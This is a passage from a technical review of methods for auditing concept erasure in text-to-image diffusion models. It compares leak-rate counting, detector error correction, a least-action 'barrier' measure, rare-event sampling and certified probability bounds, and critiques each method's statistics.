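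The limit applies only to the prompts, sampler and detector used to produce the count. Zhu's nudity test uses four short prompts that ask directly for a naked person. The 0.25% limit is for the average over these four prompts. Each prompt has only 375 images, so the limit for any one of them is about 1%. Zhu also used deterministic sampling with 25 steps, and the results of Lu and colleagues suggest that some erased concepts return more often with a random sampler.

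Starting noise also matters. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tests the same 200 prompts with one fixed starting noise per prompt and with 20 random ones. With one noise, the erasure method Receler failed seven times and ESD nine times, so Receler looked slightly better. With 20, ESD did better, failing in 212 of 4,000 images compared with Receler's 251. The first comparison was too small to rank the methods, since nine failures in 200 are compatible with any rate from about 2% to 8%.

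Language model researchers have also moved from checking single outputs to estimating probabilities. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that models can seem to have unlearned information when they always choose the most likely next word, but still leak it when they sample words at random. They proposed the upper Clopper–Pearson limit as a measure of leakage.

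### How much depends on the detector

Zhu's leak rates for nudity depend heavily on the prompts and the detector. The I2P column uses that collection's 931 sexual prompts, which don't explicitly request nudity. The second detector classifies the whole image, while NudeNet detects exposed body parts.

| Model | Explicit prompts, NudeNet | Explicit prompts, second detector | I2P prompts, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
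| Original | 88.2% | 44.3% | 19.7% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 43.1% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | – | 1.4% |

SLD, which steers the sampler without changing the weights, hardly reduced nudity under explicit prompts. Zhu notes that its leak rate is six times as high under these prompts as on I2P, whereas methods that edit the weights are stable. This is true of UCE and RECE, but ESD's rate rises about fivefold. The original model's rate also rises more than fourfold, so most of SLD's increase comes from the prompts.

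For objects, Zhu counts an image as a leak if the concept is among a classifier's five most likely labels. By this lenient rule, churches appeared in 85.9% of images after erasure with UCE. Lu and colleagues recognised the erased concept in only 4.4% of UCE's images, averaged over 13 concepts. The two studies differ in more than the counting rule, but a leak rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what counts as a leak.

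A manual review of 1,800 detected items in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet both misses nudity and raises false alarms. Xiang and colleagues describe 118 images, of which NudeNet flagged 36 and their stricter test for recognisable anatomy flagged none. However, their test missed four of 19 positive cases during calibration. Detectors can disagree even more on newer models. *TEA* (2026), a paper on erasure, reports that NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set of images from the unedited FLUX.1-dev, while another detector, LlavaGuard, rated 11.5% of the same images unsafe.

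If the detector's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of images with nudity that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of images without nudity that it passes. Zhu tried sensitivities from 90% to 98% and specificities from 95% to 99%. Correcting for these error rates changes UCE's 16.4% to between 12.3% and 17.3%, and RECE's 1.4% to between 0% and 0.45%. The images flagged for RECE could therefore be mostly false alarms, even though its confidence interval excludes zero, because that interval accounts only for sampling error and not for the detector's mistakes.

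The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the rates. For explicit prompts, the ranking was the same under both detectors, but on I2P, ESD and RECE swapped places under the second detector. The correction also preserves the ranking if the detector's error rates are the same for every model. They may differ if one edit leaves skin-coloured textures that trigger the detector and another does not.

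### The cost of forcing the concept

Zhu's main method, least-action auditing, measures how large a push the denoising process needs for the erased model to produce the concept, whereas counting treats generation as a black box. The method is based on an exact result from probability theory.

Let $E$ be the event that the finished image shows the concept, and let $\mathbb{P}$ describe the erased model's own random runs. Now add a push $u_\tau$ at every moment $\tau$ of generation, in the place where the sampler's random noise enters, and call the distribution of the pushed runs $\mathbb{Q}^u$. Then

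$$-\log\mathbb{P}(E)=\inf_{u:\,\mathbb{Q}^u(E)=1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^u}\left[\frac12\int_0^T\|u_\tau\|^2\,d\tau\right]$$

The squared size of a push can be summed over a whole run and averaged over runs. The right-hand side is the smallest value of this average among all pushes that make every run end with the concept. This minimum, which Zhu calls the barrier, equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the concept appears without any push. It is 0.7 for a concept that appears in half of all runs and 13.8 for one that appears once in a million runs.

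For example, suppose a particle drifts at random, and its final position has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It ends beyond 3 in 0.135% of runs, so the barrier is 6.6. A steady push that would carry the particle exactly to 3 without noise takes an effort of only $3^2/2=4.5$, but with noise it succeeds just half the time. Pushes that adjust to the particle's position can make every run succeed, but they take an effort of at least 6.6.

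Nobody can search all possible pushes for an image generator. Zhu uses a deterministic sampler with 20 steps and optimises one push per step to minimise

$$\frac12\sum_t\|u_t\|^2\Delta t+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\kappa-h(x_0)\big)$$

The first term measures the size of the pushes. The second is a penalty that is zero once the detector score $h$ of the finished image $x_0$ reaches the threshold $\kappa$. The weights stay frozen, and the prompt names the concept throughout.

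An optimiser can easily find an image that satisfies one detector without showing the concept. Zhu therefore requires two detectors to agree:

$$h=\min\big(h_{\text{CLIP}}-\kappa_1,\;k\,(m_{\text{DINO}}-\kappa_2)\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{CLIP}}$ is a CLIP score, and $m_{\text{DINO}}$ measures whether the image is closer to examples of the concept than to other examples according to DINOv2, a separately trained image network. The constant $k$ puts the two on a similar scale, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are their thresholds. Taking the minimum prevents a high score from one detector from making up for a low score from the other. The optimiser still works on the combined score, so it could in principle raise both scores without producing the concept. It is therefore important that Zhu counted leaks with entirely different detectors.

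### Where the push falls in the run

Because the method has a separate push for each step, it also shows how the pushes are distributed over the run. Most of the pushing happens in the early steps. For nudity and parachutes after UCE and for churches after RECE, the centre of mass of the squared pushes lies within the first 17% of generation. For artistic styles it lies somewhat later, at about step 5 of 20.

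To test whether the early pushes do the work, Zhu set either the first or the second half of them to zero and ran the model again from the same starting noise:

| Concept and method | Full cost | Cost without early pushes | Cost without late pushes | Concept returns without early pushes | Concept returns without late pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute, UCE | 84 | 2 | 82 | 33% of runs | 100% of runs |
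| Church, RECE | 173 | 5 | 168 | Never | Never |

For nudity after UCE, where the barrier is close to zero, the concept returned whichever half of the pushes was missing. For the church, the late pushes account for only about 3% of the cost, but the concept doesn't return without them.

The early concentration fits the evidence from prompt switching that large changes have to happen early, but part of it comes from the method itself. The push enters the noise prediction with a factor of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which is close to 1 when the image is mostly noise and close to 0 when it is nearly clean, so a late push of the same size has less effect. The profile shows where the erased model is easiest to redirect, which is not necessarily where the erasure edit acts.

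### How well the barrier predicts leaks

Zhu compared barriers and leak rates for 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, covering nudity and five objects. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher barrier always goes with a lower leak rate. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that erase the same concept, the one with the higher barrier leaked less. These are the values for the methods that edit weights, apart from golf balls:

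| Concept and method | Barrier | Leak rate | Negative log of the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| Nudity, ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| Nudity, RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |
| Church, UCE | 75.9 | 85.9% | 0.2 |
| Church, RECE | 279.4 | 7.0% | 2.7 |
| Garbage truck, UCE | 90.0 | 76.7% | 0.3 |
| Garbage truck, RECE | 268.7 | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Parachute, UCE | 156.3 | 21.4% | 1.5 |
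| Parachute, RECE | 283.8 | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Gas pump, UCE | 286 | 26% | 1.3 |

SLD's barrier for nudity is close to zero, in keeping with its leak rate of 85.5%.

The perfect score in the 18 comparisons is less impressive than it sounds, because 11 of them compare SLD, which barely suppresses these concepts, with a method that edits the weights. Of the other seven, three are among the nudity models and four compare UCE with RECE on an object. Random barriers would get all seven right about once in 96 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But always predicting that RECE beats UCE would also have got the four object comparisons right, without any measurement.

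Zhu also tested a much simpler predictor, the total change that an edit makes to the key and value matrices. When Zhu left each concept out in turn, this predictor ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly, compared with 18 of 18 for the barrier. It needs the original weights and can't be used for SLD, which doesn't change any weights. Where the simple predictor can be used, the evidence doesn't show that the barrier predicts leaks better.

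Computing a barrier doesn't save much time either. Zhu reports that counting leaks in 1,500 images takes a few minutes per model on one graphics processor, and that computing a barrier takes one to five minutes. A barrier would be most useful for concepts that leak too rarely to count, but nearly all the combinations in the validation have leak rates above 1%.

### Why the values are not probabilities

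In theory, the barrier equals the negative logarithm of the leak probability, but the estimates in the table are far from this value. Taken literally, ESD's barrier of 75.5 would mean that nudity appears in about one in $10^{33}$ images, whereas NudeNet flagged almost one in ten. The two measurements use different detectors, but detector error could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

Averaging over starting noises probably explains part of the discrepancy, because the mean cost reflects the difficult noises and the leak rate depends on the easy ones. Zhu computes the cost separately for a few starting noises and takes the mean. If one noise in ten produces the concept without any push and each of the others needs a push with a cost of 84, the mean cost is about 76. Yet the concept appears in at least 10% of images, which corresponds to a barrier of at most 2.3.

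Optimisation errors also raise the values. When Zhu increased the number of optimisation rounds from 60 to 150, the barriers fell by roughly 40% to 50%:

| Concept and method | 60 rounds | 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Church, RECE | 240 | 146 |
| Garbage truck, RECE | 249 | 122 |
| Parachute, UCE | 250 | 143 |

Zhu states that the ranking stayed the same, but these three values change order. The church has the lowest barrier after 60 rounds and the highest after 150. The initial differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 8 to 38, so the initial order meant little. The parachute under UCE also has a barrier of 250 here but 156 in the main comparison. The gaps between the three nudity models are much larger and should be more reliable.

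The estimates can also be too low. Zhu treats each one as an upper limit on the true barrier, but the solver only has to bring a noise-free run up to the threshold. As with the drifting particle, this can take less effort than making every random run succeed.

Zhu's claims are therefore only about ranks, and even these are reliable only within one concept. ESD's barrier for nudity (75.5) is nearly identical to UCE's for churches (75.9), but their leak rates are 9.8% and 85.9%, so no single barrier value could serve as a pass mark for all concepts.

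Checks on simpler problems don't establish that the estimates are reliable for erased concepts. In a two-dimensional diffusion with known probabilities, the estimates were in the right order and fairly close to the right scale. In the unedited Stable Diffusion, Zhu raised the detector threshold for Van Gogh's style in seven stages and found that the barrier rose each time. But any sensible measure of difficulty should rise when the target becomes harder to reach.

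### What a high barrier leaves open

A high barrier may only mean that the optimiser failed to bring the concept back. When both detectors had to agree that the concept had returned, the optimiser succeeded in all eight UCE models that Zhu tested but in only two of five ESD models. The values recorded for the other three ESD models therefore come from unsuccessful attempts. Zhu acknowledges that although a low barrier shows that the concept can return easily, a high barrier does not prove that it can't.

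A high barrier doesn't establish that the concept is gone from the weights. Across 31 erased models, Zhu found average barriers of 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for SLD, and concluded that ESD removes the concept from the model's noise predictions. But the ESD models were ESD-x, and completion tests suggest that ESD-x mostly steers the model away from a concept it can still draw. The two results are compatible because Zhu solves for the push using a prompt that names the concept. An edit that reverses the prompt's effect opposes the push at every step, so avoidance alone can produce a high barrier. Solving with an empty prompt, for both the original and the erased model, would be a better test of removal.

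Other text inputs can also bring the erased concept back. Among the 31 models, those with higher barriers tended to resist searches for such inputs better (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.74), but the searches still succeeded on some models with high barriers. Zhu recommends using both kinds of test.

Nearly all of these results come from one author's work on one base model. Zhu repeated the test for two objects on BK-SDM-small, a compressed version of Stable Diffusion, and again found that erasure raised the barrier and lowered the leak rate. Rectified-flow models would need a new definition of the barrier, because the current formula requires random noise during sampling and their sampling is deterministic.

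### Repairing a model with what the audit finds

Zhu also used the audit to improve erased models. The repair collects two kinds of images that still show the concept, those produced by the cheapest pushes and those flagged during ordinary sampling. It finds text vectors that evoke these images, then removes their effect with a closed-form edit like UCE's. Zhu tuned the edit on one set of starting noises and tested it on 1,500 fresh ones. The controls used the same kind of edit without information from the audit:

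| What the additional edit targets | Nudity after UCE | Church after RECE |
|---|---|---|
| No additional edit | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| Text vectors from the audit | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| The concept's name again | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| One computed adversarial vector | 87.2% | 9.5% |
| Ten random directions | 1.4% | 8.8% |

For nudity, the repair left no detections in 1,500 images, and a second detector not used in the repair flagged only 0.13%. But random directions achieved most of this reduction, lowering the rate from 16.2% to 1.4%. The audit's information clearly matters more for churches, where random directions made the leak slightly worse. It also mattered for golf balls after UCE, where the rate was 4.1% with the audit's directions and 53.8% with random ones.

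The church repair missed two of the four criteria Zhu had set in advance, the limits on the leak rate and on changes to unrelated images. A gentler version chosen afterwards had almost the same leak rate, 2.3%, and changed unrelated images less.

These controls show that images of the concept generated by the erased model are useful for repairing it. They don't show that the least-action method is needed to find those images, because some came from ordinary sampling. A repair using only flagged samples would test whether the method is needed. After the nudity repair, the barrier also rose from about zero to 245, but the leak rate on fresh noises is better evidence because the edit had targeted the audit's own findings. New prompts would test the repair further.

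### Probabilities too small to count

Counting becomes impractical for rare events. The relative error of a count from $N$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $p$ is the probability of the event (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*). Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% would take about ten million images.

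The method runs many samples at once and steers them towards the event at each denoising step. Steering makes the event appear far too often, so each sample is given a weight based on how much less likely its path would have been without steering. From time to time, the method drops samples with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. At the end, the weighted share of samples that show the event is used to estimate its true probability.

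Even with poor steering, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. Better steering only makes it vary less. Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on extreme hot and dry weather in a climate model. For events with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, counting needed between 9 and 1,413 times as much computation as their method.

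Zhu tried a related idea on a two-dimensional problem, steering samples with the optimised push and then correcting for it. The method estimated a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Neither study applied this kind of estimate to an erased image generator. It would suit the problem well because it would convert the push into a probability instead of a rank.

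However, if an erased model has several ways to draw a church and the steering finds only one, a typical run will give too low an estimate. The estimator is unbiased only because a rare run will find the other ways and give a very high estimate. Researchers would need to check the method first on models whose leak rates are high enough to measure by direct counting.

### Certifying a region of text vectors

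Mansi and colleagues bound the leak probability over a region of text vectors because the result of a search depends on how long it runs. In tests on nudity in SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few steps, searches for text inputs never succeeded against ESD or UCE with 100 attempts. With 10,000 attempts, they succeeded in 8% of cases against ESD and 65% against UCE, and the rates were still rising.

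Their method takes a concept prompt's text vector and moves it along one direction associated with the concept. A first classifier checks whether the moved vector still represents the concept. If it does, the erased model generates an image from it, and a second classifier checks the image. Let $\hat p_1$ be the share of vectors that fail the first check and $\hat p_2$ the share of generated images in which the second classifier finds the concept. The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

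$$p^*\le \hat p_1+\hat p_2+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+m$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability that the concept appears, $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the measured error rates of the two classifiers, and $m$ is the sum of four margins for sampling error. The bound includes $\hat p_1$ because Mansi and colleagues cautiously count every vector that fails the first check as a possible leak.

They work through an example with violent content in the unedited SDXL-Turbo, at 99% confidence:

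| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Vectors that fail the first check ($\hat p_1$) | 26.8% |
| Images in which the classifier finds violence ($\hat p_2$) | 15.8% |
| Errors of the two classifiers ($\hat e_1+\hat e_2$) | 27.1% |
| Sampling margins ($m$) | 4.0% |
| Total | 73.7% |

So the certified upper bound on the share of images containing violence is 73.7%. Images in which the classifier found violence account for only 15.8 percentage points of this.

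The guarantee covers the average over text vectors in the region, not the worst one, although Mansi and colleagues describe it as holding uniformly. It also requires labelled examples that resemble the vectors and images in the test, and the correct label is hard to determine for a text vector that has been moved to the edge of a concept.

It also requires independent trials. In the main experiments, about 138,000 trials of the first check come from only 600 prompts per concept, each moved by about 230 distances. Mansi and colleagues correctly argue that the inequality they use allows this, but the result then applies only to variations of these 600 prompts. To generalise to new prompts of the same kind, each prompt must count as one independent trial, and the margin for the first check grows from 0.5 to about 7.6 percentage points.

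They applied the method to six erasure methods, three categories of concept and two models, which gives 36 average bounds. The lowest are 5.1% for artistic styles and 5.3% for celebrities, both for UCE in SD-Turbo. These values are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The two classifiers had average error rates of 5.8% and 6.9% in SD-Turbo, so with margins totalling 4%, the bound should be at least about 16.7% even if the method counts no failures. Either the classifiers were much better for these concepts, or the published values leave out the error terms. In the second case, the guaranteed bounds are considerably higher than the published ones.

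In 32 of the 36 cases, the published upper bound on the leak probability is higher than the success rate of every search the researchers ran for text inputs that bring the concept back. They take this as a sign that searches miss much of the remaining risk. That may be true, but the bound could also be high because it is loose. For celebrities erased from SD-Turbo with a method called SSD, the bound is 65.2% and the best search succeeded in 13.3% of cases, but the true leak probability could be anywhere below the bound.

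In the other four cases, a search exceeded the bound. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a search can choose inputs outside the region the bound covers. Mansi and colleagues note that the successful prompts were often gibberish, but users can still type them, so the certificate can't replace a search.

The three approaches answer different questions:

| | Counting samples | Least-action barrier | Certificate |
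|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | A fixed list of prompts | The prompt used during optimisation | Text vectors near 600 prompts, along one direction |
| Result | A leak rate with an interval | A ranking of models for one concept | An upper limit on an average probability |
| Detector errors | Not included | Reduced by requiring two detectors | Included in the limit |
| Use of the denoising steps | None | A separate push at each step | None |
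| Reported time per model | A few minutes | 1 to 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

A researcher could combine the strengths of the first and the last by sampling text vectors from a stated region, generating one image from each, and directly counting the images that show the concept. In the worked example, the second classifier found violence in 15.8% of roughly 12,270 images, which alone would give an interval of about 15% to 16.5%. Most of the gap between that interval and 73.7% comes from the failed first checks and from classifier errors, and direct counting would avoid only the failed checks. People could measure the classifier errors on the erased model's output by labelling a random sample of the images. If the concept rarely leaks, though, even a 1% false-alarm rate would hide the leak, so people would have to look at every flagged image.
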